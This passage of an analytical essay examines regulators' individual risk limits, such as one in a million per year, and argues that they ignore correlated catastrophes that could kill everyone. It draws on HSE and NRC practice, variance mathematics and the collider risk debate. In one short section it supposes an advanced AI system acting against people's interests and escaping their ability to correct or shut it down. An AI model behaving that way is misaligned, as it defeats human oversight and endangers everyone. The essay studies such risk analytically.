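# Individual risk limits and catastrophes that would harm everyone at once

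## What a limit on individual risk says, and what it leaves out

An individual risk limit caps the chance that a hazard kills any one person. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors, food and polluted land use such limits, and a common level is one in a million. Many regulators treat a smaller chance of death as negligible or close to it. If a hazard would kill either everyone on Earth or no one, each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that everyone dies. A limit of one in a million per person per year would therefore allow a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction every year. Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause such a catastrophe, so the problem now bears on AI policy as well as on factories and reactors.

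Individual risk is the probability, usually per year, that a given hazard kills a given person. Expected deaths, or population risk, is the average number of deaths once each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. It equals the sum of everyone's individual risks:

expected deaths = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

where p₁ is the first person's individual risk, p₂ the second person's, and so on through all n people. If 8 billion people each bear a risk of one in a million per year, expected deaths come to 8,000 a year. The sum is the same whether people would die separately or all together. A societal risk criterion has a different subject, namely events. It is a rule about how often accidents that kill many people at once may occur.

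### The British and American numbers

The best-known British figures come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions. For members of the public, an individual risk of death above one in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, and HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk below one in a million per year is broadly acceptable. Risks between these two boundaries are tolerable, meaning that people put up with them for the sake of some benefit and the operator must keep them as low as reasonably practicable. HSE still presents the document as the approach its inspectors use, on a web page updated in July 2024.

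In Britain, a risk of one in a million a year is the level below which HSE usually stops pressing for further precautions, not a strict cap. Even below that level, operators must take any that are reasonably practicable. HSE also describes its numbers as guidelines to interpret with common sense. The upper boundary, one in 10,000 a year, is the nearest thing to a cap. If it were applied on its own to a hazard that kills everyone or no one, a yearly chance of human extinction of just under one in 10,000 would fall in the tolerable region.

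HSE does not apply it on its own. The same document acknowledges that each person's average risk can be low while the total across the population is unacceptable, as public reaction to a railway disaster may show. For large accidents at a single industrial site it therefore adds a societal criterion, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year. (Extending that point to other numbers of deaths produces what engineers call an F-N line, the highest allowed frequency F of events that kill N or more people.)

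A hazard can meet either the individual limit or the societal criterion and fail the other. Suppose an explosion at a chemical works has a yearly chance of one in 6,000 and would certainly kill the same 50 neighbours. The works meets the societal criterion, but each neighbour's yearly risk of one in 6,000 is above the individual limit. Now suppose a railway carries dangerous goods past 10 million people, and once in a thousand years an accident kills 50 of them at random. Each person's risk is about one in 200 million per year, far inside the broadly acceptable region, but the railway fails the societal criterion by a factor of five.

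American nuclear regulation also has a goal for individual risk, but expresses it as a ratio. Under the safety goal policy of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reactor accidents should add no more than one tenth of one percent to the risk of prompt death that an average person living within a mile of the plant already faces from other accidents. White (2024) explains the arithmetic in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*. The NRC takes the ordinary accident risk to be 5 in 10,000 per year, and a thousandth of that is 5 in 10 million, or one in 2 million. Motor vehicle deaths, as counted in the 1970s, made up about half of the 5 in 10,000. Using American accident data for 2022, which include a steep rise in drug overdoses, would raise the result to 6.8 in 10 million. A goal defined this way becomes looser when other accidental deaths become more common. A parallel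 goal for cancer works out to one in 500,000 per year.

The NRC uses these goals to judge its regulations as a whole, and does not use them as the sole basis for licensing a plant. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the policy statement had not changed since 1986.

White's account of how NRC staff turn the prompt-death goal into a limit on accidents makes it easy to see where the number of people drops out. Let f be the yearly frequency of an accident, P the number of people within its reach, and c the chance that the accident, if it happens, kills any one of them. The accident then causes P × c deaths on average. To get back to the risk per person, the analyst divides by P:

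individual risk = f × (P × c) ÷ P = f × c

The staff put c at about 3 in 100 for the worst early release of radiation they used from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia. The goal of one in 2 million then allows such a release about once in 60,000 years, which the NRC tightens to once in 100,000 years in practice. The release would kill about three people if 100 were in range and about 300 if 10,000 were, but the allowed frequency would be the same.

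For a hazard that kills everyone it reaches, c is 1, so the allowed frequency equals the individual limit. That is one in 2 million per year, whether the hazard would kill a village or the whole human race.

In 1985 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discussed the cancer goal, which the draft policy had worded as a limit on risk to "the population" near a plant. According to the NRC history, the committee still classed it as an individual goal because it was "not related to the number of persons affected."

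### The same risk for 10,000 people and for 100 million

The fullest criticism of this feature comes from the legal scholar Matthew Adler. In *Against "Individual Risk"* (2005), he surveyed how American health and safety agencies make decisions and found that individual risk was central to many of those decisions. The Environmental Protection Agency listed a carcinogen as hazardous waste if dumping it would give highly exposed people a risk of death above one in 10,000. The Food and Drug Administration traditionally used a threshold of one in a million for carcinogens in food. The workplace safety agency generally treated a risk above one in 1,000 to any worker as significant.

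Several of the American thresholds apply to a whole lifetime, while HSE's apply to a single year. A lifetime risk of one in a million, spread evenly over 70 years, is about one in 70 million per year, so two regulators who both cite "one in a million" can mean risks that differ by a factor of about 70.

Adler compares three hazards, each of which imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on every person exposed. The first three columns below are his. The last column follows from them if each person's risk is independent of everyone else's.

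| Hazard | People exposed | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminants leaking from an isolated waste dump | 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| A toxin used in certain workplaces | 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| A chemical in drinking water | 100 million | 100 | practically certain |

A one-in-a-million test gives the same result in all three cases, even though the dump will almost certainly kill no one and the drinking water will almost certainly kill dozens of people. Adler calls this insensitivity to population size a crucial deficit and concludes that regulators should rely on population risk or another measure that accounts for how many people a hazard reaches.

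There is some good reason to ignore the number of people exposed. HSE says that limits on individual risk rest on equity, the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. That right is no weaker for someone with few neighbours. If an industrial plant exposes each of 50 people to a one in 1,000 risk of death per year, the expected deaths are 0.05 a year. That would look trivial in a national total, but each of the 50 bears ten times HSE's upper limit for the public.

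This argument supports a ceiling on the risk any one person may have to bear. It gives much less support to a floor, a low level of risk below which a regulator stops looking, and the drinking water is allowed because its risk falls below that floor. Adler's example doesn't undermine the ceiling, but it removes most of the case for the floor, at least where the exposed population is large.

His remedy solves only part of the opening puzzle. Counting expected deaths takes the size of the population into account, so a one-in-a-million annual risk to all of humanity amounts to 8,000 deaths a year instead of seeming negligible. But a pollutant that kills about 8,000 people a year worldwide, one at a time, has the same expected death toll. Neither individual risk nor expected deaths reflects whether people would die together.

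### Frequency and degree of belief

A probability of one in a million can mean two different things. It can be a frequency in a group, meaning that if a million people live with the hazard for a year, about one of them dies of it. HSE's figure for gas is a frequency, found by counting deaths and dividing by the population. In the five years to 1998/9, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from gas killed about one in 1.51 million members of the British public each year.

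Even a frequency this well established depends on which group it is calculated for. HSE observes that landlords who skip safety checks on gas heaters put their tenants at greater risk. Such a tenant belongs both to the population of Great Britain and to the much smaller group of people with unchecked heaters, and the frequency differs between the two groups.

On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone with certain evidence should be that an event will happen. It doesn't require a group, and it changes as the evidence changes. Two careful assessors with different evidence can reach different numbers without either having made a mistake. In Adler's analysis, the agencies' individual risk is a frequency, but a regulator who aims to make people's lives go better needs degrees of belief. The regulator has to decide now about a particular hazard, and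 can base that decision only on what the evidence supports.

Reactor safety falls somewhere between the two. Engineers have counts of how often pumps and valves fail, but to estimate the chance of a large early release at a given plant, they have to combine such data with models of how an accident would unfold. The NRC history quotes the agency's advisory committee's 1987 list of the result's limitations, which includes doubtful data, imperfect understanding of important physical processes and inevitably incomplete analysis. An estimate of 5 in 10 million per year from such a model involves a good deal of judgment.

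A risk limit cannot be interpreted as a frequency when the hazard would kill everyone. There is only one humanity, so there is no set of comparable worlds in which to count extinctions. The record of past years always shows a frequency of zero, because no one would survive to record an extinction. A limit of one in a million per year on such a hazard is in effect a limit on somebody's degree of belief, and anyone who writes the limit has to decide whose belief counts and on what evidence.

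### Which AI hazards could reach nearly everyone

Two AI hazards could harm everyone at once. One is loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against people's interests and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Software can copy itself and run wherever there are computers, so living far from the source would not protect people as it does with a nuclear reactor. The other is an engineered pandemic, in which someone uses AI to help design or produce a disease that spreads from person to person. Either might leave some survivors, but that would barely change the probability that a limit on individual risk allows. If a catastrophe would kill 99 people in every 100, a limit of one in a million per person per year allows it a yearly chance of about 1.01 in a million.

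Most everyday AI failures, by contrast, harm only the few people involved, as when a chatbot gives one patient dangerous medical advice or a driverless car hits a pedestrian. A fault in software that many cars share could cause a cluster of crashes, but only among people on or near the roads where those cars drive. Adler's objection is the one that applies to hazards like these. A chatbot that gave each of a billion users a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a fatal error would cause about 1,000 deaths a year, even though each user's risk would be at the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable region.

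## How the same individual risk can mean scattered deaths or the death of everyone

Scattered chatbot errors and a catastrophe that kills everybody can carry the same individual risk. A puzzle that the economist Thomas Schelling posed in 1968 shows how. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) quotes it in a review of how people regard disasters. A family of four has to fly and can choose among four aircraft. One has a fatal defect, and nobody knows which. If the four take separate planes, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that they all live and a one in four chance that they all die. Either way, each person's risk is one in four, so the expected number of deaths is one.

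Only the link between the four people's fates has changed, which affects the spread of possible death tolls but not the average.

### The average and the spread

Let N be the number of people a hazard threatens and p the individual risk, the same for each of them. For each person, let X be 1 if the hazard kills that person in a given year and 0 if it doesn't. The year's deaths are then the sum X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N. The average value of each X is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is p. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so

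expected deaths = Np

This calculation doesn't depend on whether people die independently or all together, because adding up the toll person by person instead of outcome by outcome only changes the order of the addition. For the family on one plane, the sum over outcomes is ¼ × 4 = 1, and for the family on four planes, the sum over people is 4 × ¼ = 1.

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance between the actual and expected numbers of deaths. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is measured in deaths. For one person, X is either 1 − p above its average, with probability p, or p below it, with probability 1 − p. The variance of X is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

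For a sum, the variances of the separate terms are not enough. According to a rule called Bienaymé's identity, which Gundersen (2024), in *Bienaymé's identity*, writes out with the correlations showing, one must also add the covariance of every pair, counting each pair in both orders. For two people, the covariance is the probability that both die minus p², the probability that both would die if their fates were independent. Dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the correlation r, which is 0 if the two fates are independent and 1 if the two people always live or die together. There are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so if every pair has the same correlation,

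variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

We can check the formula with the family example. If all four fly together, r = 1 and the formula gives a variance of 4 × ¼ × ¾ × 4 = 3. Calculating the variance directly gives the same result, since there is a one in four chance of three deaths more than the average and a three in four chance of one fewer. If they fly on separate planes, exactly one of them always dies, so the variance is zero and r must be −1/3. The correlation is negative because one person's death guarantees that the other three are safe.

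People's individual risks usually differ, for instance with age or distance from a chemical works. The average number of deaths is still the sum of the individual risks, but the correlation between two people's deaths cannot reach 1 if their risks differ. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) gives the upper limit for any two people, which is about 0.32 if one person's yearly risk is ten in a million and the other's is one in a million. A hazard that kills everyone or no one gives everyone the same individual risk.

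### Eight billion people at one in a million

If N is 8 billion and p is one in a million per year, expected deaths are 8,000 a year, as in the previous section.

Suppose first that the risk is scattered, so that r = 0. The variance is then just under 8,000 and the standard deviation about 89. In 95 years out of 100, the toll would be between about 7,825 and 8,175. The chance of a year without deaths is (1 − p) to the power of 8 billion, a decimal with more than 3,400 zeros after the point. Lightning is close to this kind of hazard. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) puts the yearly chance of death by lightning at one in 10 million and adds that lightning generally kills one person at a time. That rate means about six deaths a year in a country of 60 million people.

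Negative correlation between deaths could make the toll even steadier, but among 8 billion people the average correlation can be only very slightly negative. In the steadiest case, such as a lottery that picked exactly 8,000 victims every year, the standard deviation would be zero instead of 89.

If the risk is shared, the correlation r between any two people's deaths is 1. Each year there is a 0.999999 probability that nobody dies and a 0.000001 probability that all 8 billion people die. The average is 8,000 deaths a year, but no year has a death toll close to that. The standard deviation is 8 million, a thousand times the average.

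Some scientists have considered an expected number of deaths meaningless when that number could never actually occur. Around 1999, a few people worried that a new US particle collider at Brookhaven might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical form of matter that could consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was no more than 2 in 100 million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that figure by a world population of 6 billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had called such a multiplication "absurd".

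The multiplication is correct. The 120 deaths are an average over two possible outcomes, no deaths or the death of everyone, and not a forecast. The average is needed to compare the collider with hazards that kill people one at a time. The 2 in 100 million was an upper bound on the collider's risk, not an estimate of it, and Kent accepts that the true risk is zero if current physics is right.

### How little correlation is enough

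Even a correlation of one in a million between people's deaths raises the standard deviation from about 89 to about 8,000, which is as large as the average. With that correlation, (N − 1)r is about 8 billion × 0.000001, or 8,000, so the bracket in the variance formula becomes 1 + 8,000 and the variance rises to about 64 million.

A correlation of one in a million would be almost impossible to notice between two people. Learning that one has died would leave the other's risk at one in a million if their fates were independent, and raise it to two in a million with this correlation. The effect on the variance of the total is large only because there are so many pairs. The formula adds 8 billion variances but 64 quintillion covariances (64 followed by 18 zeros).

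Two hazards can have the same individual risk, pairwise correlation and standard deviation of yearly deaths, to within a fraction of a percent, but very different worst years. For example, one hazard might kill nobody in half of all years and about 16,000 people in each of the others. Another might cause about 8,000 scattered deaths every year and also have a one-in-a-trillion yearly chance of killing everybody. The worst year has about 16,000 deaths under the first hazard and 8 billion under the second.

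So even the standard deviation leaves out something that matters. Bernard and colleagues prove that this difficulty doesn't arise with two people. If their individual risks stay fixed, a higher correlation always comes with a higher chance that both die, a higher variance and a more catastrophic distribution of deaths. By "more catastrophic" they mean that the average stays the same but probability shifts towards the extremes.

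With three people, zero correlation between each pair no longer guarantees that the deaths are independent. In one example, each person has a 50% chance of dying and every pair has a correlation of exactly zero. Nobody dies with probability one quarter, and exactly two people die with probability three quarters, so all three never die together. If the deaths were independent, all three would die one time in eight. Pairwise correlations alone are therefore not enough to determine how likely a very large group is to die together. That requires knowing how the hazard works.

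### Hazards with a common cause

People's fates usually become correlated because one event can affect many of them. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars. It might make the risks of good and bad drivers more equal, but a software bug could make it fail in every car on the same day.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem. They often install identical back-up components in case one fails, but a design fault will be present in every copy. In an example from HSE's nuclear document, the main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system then fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. Multiplying the two gives one accident in 10 million years, which HSE calls remote enough, unless some event that affects the pumps could also affect the shutdown system.

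A single event that disables both safety systems can easily matter more than independent failures. If an earthquake with a yearly chance of one in 100,000 would disable both, accidents become about 100 times as frequent as multiplying the systems' separate failure chances suggests. One remedy is to have different teams design the back-ups independently. HSE reports that this works well for simple devices but may help only modestly with complex ones, because experiments on software suggest that separate designers sometimes make similar mistakes.

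A simple model, which statisticians call a common-shock model, describes hazards of this kind with two numbers. A shock occurs with yearly probability q. If it occurs, it kills each person with probability f, independently of the others. If it doesn't, nobody dies. A person dies only if the shock comes and is then fatal to that person, so

individual risk = qf

This is the same as the NRC's calculation for a reactor accident, except that f here is the share of people killed rather than how often the accident happens.

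The correlation follows from the definitions above. Both members of a pair die with probability qf², so their covariance is qf² − (qf)², or q(1 − q)f². Dividing by qf(1 − qf) gives

r = f(1 − q) ÷ (1 − qf)

When shocks are rare, q is close to zero and r is nearly f, so the correlation between any two people's fates is about the share of the population that the shock would kill.

Each of the three hazards in this table imposes an individual risk of one in a million per year on 8 billion people, so the expected number of deaths from each is 8,000 a year.

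| Yearly chance of the shock (q) | Chance that it kills any one person (f) | Deaths if it comes | Standard deviation of yearly deaths | Chance of at least one shock in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 8 billion | 8 million | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 800 million | 2.5 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 8 million | 253,000 | 9.5% |

A pandemic engineered with the help of AI might belong in any of these rows, depending on how deadly it was and how far it spread. A limit of one in a million allows all three hazards, since it lets a shock that would kill a tenth as many people happen ten times as often. Whether a limit should be stricter for larger death tolls is a question for the criteria that regulators apply to large accidents.

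The standard deviations in the table are much larger than the 89 of the scattered case, but in most centuries none of these shocks would happen. Even the most frequent one has about a 90% chance of causing no deaths in a hundred years, whereas a scattered hazard with the same individual risk would kill about 8,000 people every year.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar comparison, reproduced by Rheinberger and Treich, of three environmental problems that each have 200 expected deaths. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. The standard deviations are 200,000, 200 and zero. If each risk were spread evenly over 300 million Americans, each person's chance of dying would be two in 3 million in all three cases. Sunstein thought the government should deal with the threat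 to 200 million people first, but the standard deviations measure only how much the possible death tolls vary, not whether that variation matters morally.

### From one year to a century

A yearly risk that everyone shares builds up over time, and after T years the chance that the catastrophe has happened is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

which is close to T × p as long as that product is small. The formula assumes that the risk is the same each year. It turns the two British boundaries for the public into the figures below, with the population held at 8 billion.

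| Individual risk per year | If everyone shares it: chance of extinction within a century | If it is scattered: deaths each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (intolerable above this) | about 1% | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million (broadly acceptable below this) | about 0.01% | 8,000 |

These are the outcomes each number would permit if it were the only test, but HSE applies other tests too. HSE notes that in British industry the upper limits "rarely bite" because most firms do much better.

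It is easy to overlook how a small yearly probability adds up over time. The physicists who put the collider's risk at no more than 2 in 100 million over ten years also wrote that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their bound did not show this, because if the true risk were as high as the bound allowed, 500 million years of experiments would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

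People can also learn much less from experience about a shared risk than about a scattered one. If a scattered risk causes 8,000 deaths a year, a regulator who counted every death could estimate the individual risk to within a few percent in one year. With a shared risk, the probability of surviving a hundred years is about 99% if the yearly risk is one in 10,000 and 99.99% if it is one in a million. Surviving the century would give people almost no new evidence about which risk they had faced, although the two differ by a factor of 100.

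Regulators sometimes use individual risk in place of a calculation for the whole population. HSE advises against building a housing estate near a chemical site if the yearly chance of a dangerous dose to any one resident is above one in a million. It says it lets the individual stand in for everyone because societal risk is difficult to calculate. This is reasonable for a chemical site because the inspectors also know which chemical is there, how far a cloud of it could drift and roughly how many people would live within reach. Without such information, an individual risk of one in a million a year could mean 8,000 scattered deaths every year, 8 million deaths about once in a thousand years, or a one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing q and f separately or, for a hazard with many possible outcomes, the probability of each possible number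 of deaths.

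## Whether the reasons for a one-in-a-million limit still hold when everyone shares the risk

Regulators chose limits near one in a million for hazards such as chemical works, food additives and reactors, which may kill some people but leave most unharmed. They and their advisers give several reasons for setting the limit so low. Each reason makes sense for a factory and its neighbours, but most depend on the accident leaving some people unaffected.

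### Small beside ordinary mortality

HSE defends its lower boundary mainly by comparing it with other risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person in Britain has about a one in a hundred chance of dying in a given year. An extra one in a million increases that risk by 0.01%. Using gas or electricity, or travelling by air, carries a risk of about one in a million or more, and people accept it for the benefits. HSE said in June 2025 that it was moving this framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

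In this comparison, the baseline and the new risk are both chances that one person dies. A hazard that could kill everyone also carries a risk of human extinction, and ordinary mortality is not a suitable baseline for that. Deaths at a rate of one in a hundred people a year have never threatened humanity's survival, because births make up for them. The extinction risk should be compared with the yearly chance that humanity would die out anyway.

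Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long humans have survived to estimate how high the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes could be. If that rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of one in 14,000 per year, its chance of lasting that long would have been only about one in a million, so they almost completely rule out rates that high. At one in 87,000, its chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the rate that gives a one in ten chance of survival to one in 870,000.

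Only survivors can do this calculation, so the long record might reflect only the luck that any observer must have had. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. In their simplest model, the correction less than doubles the bounds. If extinction rates were high, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would have short histories. The bounds fail only if science needs a long and almost fixed time to develop. They consider that implausible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

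These figures are ceilings on the natural rate, and other evidence suggests that the rate itself is much lower. The fossil record holds 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and allows another factor of ten for doubt about whether it would kill everyone. (Some researchers think that it would not, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*.)

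| Measure of natural risk | Yearly figure | Size of a one-in-a-million risk beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate compatible with 200,000 years of survival (near certainty) | 1 in 14,000 | about 70 times smaller |
| Likely ceiling from 200,000 years of survival | 1 in 87,000 | about 11 times smaller |
| Likely ceiling from 2 million years of survival | 1 in 870,000 | slightly smaller |
| Frequency of mass extinctions | 1 in 30 million | 30 times larger |
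| Impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid | 1 in 100 million | 100 times larger |
| Human extinction by asteroid, lower figure | 1 in a billion | 1,000 times larger |

A one-in-a-million risk is a ten-thousandth of one person's background risk, but for the species it is 100 to 1,000 times the natural danger that scientists can estimate best.

The NRC's rule sets a limit at one-tenth of one percent of a baseline risk. The agency wrote it for people living near reactors, but the same calculation works for the whole species. One-thousandth of the asteroid figures is one in 100 billion to one in a trillion per year (10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹²). A limit of one in a million is 100,000 to a million times looser.

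Applying the ratio to the survival record instead gives about one in 870 million, but that figure is not safe to use because the record gives only an upper bound on the natural rate. An upper bound is a cautious estimate of how much danger nature could pose, but using it to justify a new danger is not cautious. If the true rate is a hundred times lower, the resulting limit is a hundred times too lax.

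A defender of the one-in-a-million limit could reply that the NRC's own baseline was never purely natural, since motor vehicles accounted for about half of the accident deaths in it. Including man-made threats to humanity makes the baseline much higher. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most conservative upper bound on the natural rate.

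Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the three researchers behind those ceilings, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. That includes extinction and permanent collapse that leaves survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the largest part of his total is a one-in-ten chance from AI whose goals conflict with ours. If we leave AI out and treat the threats as independent, the remaining risk is about 7% per century, or one in 1,300 per year. A thousandth of that annual risk is roughly 0.8 in a million, so on this baseline a one-in-a-million limit for AI looks about right.

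Ord offers these figures only as rough orders of magnitude, and critics think those for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. The main difficulty, even with accurate figures, is that this kind of baseline rises whenever people create another danger, so the rule would allow more risk as humanity became more reckless. Natural hazards are a better baseline because people can't inflate them so easily, although human activity can still make them more dangerous. Governments might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, and modern travel could spread a natural disease much further than in the past.

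### The asteroid test

Some people go further and treat the natural rate as a level up to which new risks are acceptable. Kent calls this the argument of dominant risk. In its loosest version, a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks people already face. A stricter version counts only natural risks that nobody can avoid, and it became known as the asteroid test because asteroids are the best-measured of these. People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the test as a possible defence of their colliders. The physicists' bound of 2 in 100 million over the Brookhaven collider's ten-year life equals 2 in a billion per year. That passes the test if the yearly asteroid risk is one in 100 million, but fails by a factor of two if it is one in a billion. A yearly risk of one in a million fails under both asteroid estimates.

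Kent objects that one risk, however distressing, does not justify adding another that people could easily avoid. He imagines an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the risk. Its owners would get little sympathy for arguing that these deaths are negligible next to deaths from natural causes. Yet if one person in a hundred dies each year, a world of 6 billion people has 60 million deaths, and the industry adds only one for every 6,000, well within a one-tenth-of-one-percent rule. The example counts equally against the asteroid test and the comparison with ordinary mortality, since neither shows that anyone is entitled to impose the extra risk.

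He also doubts that asteroids are unavoidable, because people could find and deflect them. Astronomers have since tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the chance of one that size hitting the Earth in the coming century at one in 120,000. Based only on the long-run frequency of about one impact every 500,000 years, the chance would be one in 5,000. As monitoring improves, the estimated risk falls, and a limit tied to it should fall too.

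Defenders of the test can answer that some threshold is necessary, because no action is entirely free of extinction risk and a rule against all such risk would forbid every action. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, observes that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off events that end in global catastrophe. The First World War began after a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo. The natural rate is at least a threshold that nobody chose for their own convenience, and humanity has lived with it for a very long time. Kent says many thoughtful people find some version of the argument reasonable, though he sides with those who don't.

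Another defence appeals to benefits. HSE notes that electricity kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more by providing light, heat and life support. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar case for AI. Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development leads to extinction, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might help people survive it. This could be a good argument for taking a risk, but it can't show that the risk is negligible, and Kent insists on distinguishing the two claims.

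The asteroid test is therefore more useful for ruling out hazards than for approving them. A new hazard that is more dangerous to the species than every natural one scientists can measure is not negligible, but someone still has to justify exposing people to a less dangerous one.

### A small group near the fence

Limits on individual risk usually protect the few people who live or work closest to a hazard. Britain's former radiation adviser, the National Radiological Protection Board, wanted the operators of a nuclear waste site to keep reducing the risk until it fell below one in a million per year for the "critical group", the people whose homes or habits put them most at risk. According to Kent, such a group typically has between a few and a few hundred members. If 300 people each faced a risk of exactly one in a million per year, we would expect one death about every 3,300 years.

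American agencies also look at the people with the highest exposure. For example, Adler (2007) notes in *Why De Minimis?* that the Clean Air Act uses a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk to the "maximally exposed individual" as a trigger for considering tighter emission standards. People further from the source face less risk, so a limit on the highest individual risk keeps the average far below that limit. When advisers to the NRC drafted the first safety goals for reactors in 1980, they noted that relatively few people would face risks as high as those at the plant boundary, but they still proposed separate limits on total deaths.

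If a hazard would kill everyone at once, everyone faces the same risk, so the average risk equals the highest. At one in a million per year, expected deaths are 8,000 a year among 8 billion people, compared with 0.0003 a year among 300 people living near an industrial site. Häggström calls 8,000 deaths "an awful lot of corpses" for a single technical product, though he hesitates to base a firm prohibition on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss.

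The reasoning still works if the limit is made stricter. Keeping expected deaths below one a year among 8 billion people requires a yearly risk below one in 8 billion, which is 8,000 times stricter than one in a million. Kent derives even stricter limits from similar reasoning. One expected death is only a rough guide to what people would tolerate. Kent asks how many deaths would have been acceptable if the Brookhaven collider had been certain to cause exactly that number, and he guesses that most people would say fewer than about ten.

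### No one bears more than anyone else

The best argument for limiting individual risk is that it protects a few people from unfairly bearing most of the danger. A risk that everyone shares equally does not raise this concern, however large it is.

Suppose a regulator strictly caps each person's risk of death at one in a million per year. A dam that gives each of 100 villagers a risk of two in a million breaks the cap, although the expected toll is one death in 5,000 years. A laboratory that gives every person on Earth a risk just under one in a million complies, although its expected toll is almost 8,000 deaths a year, about 40 million times the dam's.

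An employer could meet a limit on individual risk by regularly dismissing workers and hiring replacements, so that nobody stayed near the danger for long. This would lower each person's risk without preventing any deaths. Britain's Health and Safety Executive prevents this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, whoever holds the job. A hazard that threatens the whole species spreads the risk as widely as possible, so an individual limit is least useful as a warning when the number of potential victims is greatest.

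People who bear the same risk can have unequal shares of the benefits and the decisions. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe the argument that every country bears the risks of nuclear weapons and advanced AI, while a few wealthy nations are mainly responsible for producing them. An objection to that division would be about fairness, which a limit on individual risk cannot account for because it covers only the chance of death.

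The right to protection still applies when a risk is shared, and so does the ceiling. If one in 10,000 a year is too much to impose on a villager, it is still too much when everyone else faces the same danger. HSE also considers some risks unacceptable regardless of each person's share of the risk. It believes that society rejects some hazards because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are.

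### People left to learn and rebuild

A regulator who permits a small risk usually expects to correct the decision later. HSE calls a risk tolerable only if it is periodically reviewed, and it revises standards as knowledge improves. Accidents have often prompted such revisions. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run adventure activities, even though deaths had been rare. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 also did a good deal to bring about the NRC's safety goals. According to the NRC history, the presidential commission on the accident and the NRC's own inquiry both urged the agency to explain more clearly how safe a reactor should be.

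An error in the original estimate does less harm when the risk is scattered. If a scattered worldwide risk is ten times higher than a regulator believed, the regulator can see this in the death toll within a year and intervene. If a shared risk is ten in a million per year instead of one, the average wait for the catastrophe is still 100,000 years, so nobody has any reason to notice the mistake until the catastrophe kills everyone.

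Compensation also works only if people survive to pay and receive it. Money can't reach the person who died, but it can support their family, and an insurer can pay to rebuild a town because the rest of the country is intact. Kent uses insurance to explain why it is rational to pay more than the expected loss to avoid a large one. Nobody can buy a policy that pays out after extinction. A catastrophe that killed 99 people in 100 would leave 80 million survivors, but the insurers, courts and governments that arrange compensation might not survive.

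People can still learn something from near misses, smaller accidents of the same type and the physics of the hazard. But small events are useful only if they resemble the large one, and sometimes no small version exists. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists had to work out on paper whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Häggström recounts that they judged this very unlikely in their report but ended it by calling further work "highly desirable". The test had gone ahead without it, and their reasoning was right.

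### Checking against the death statistics

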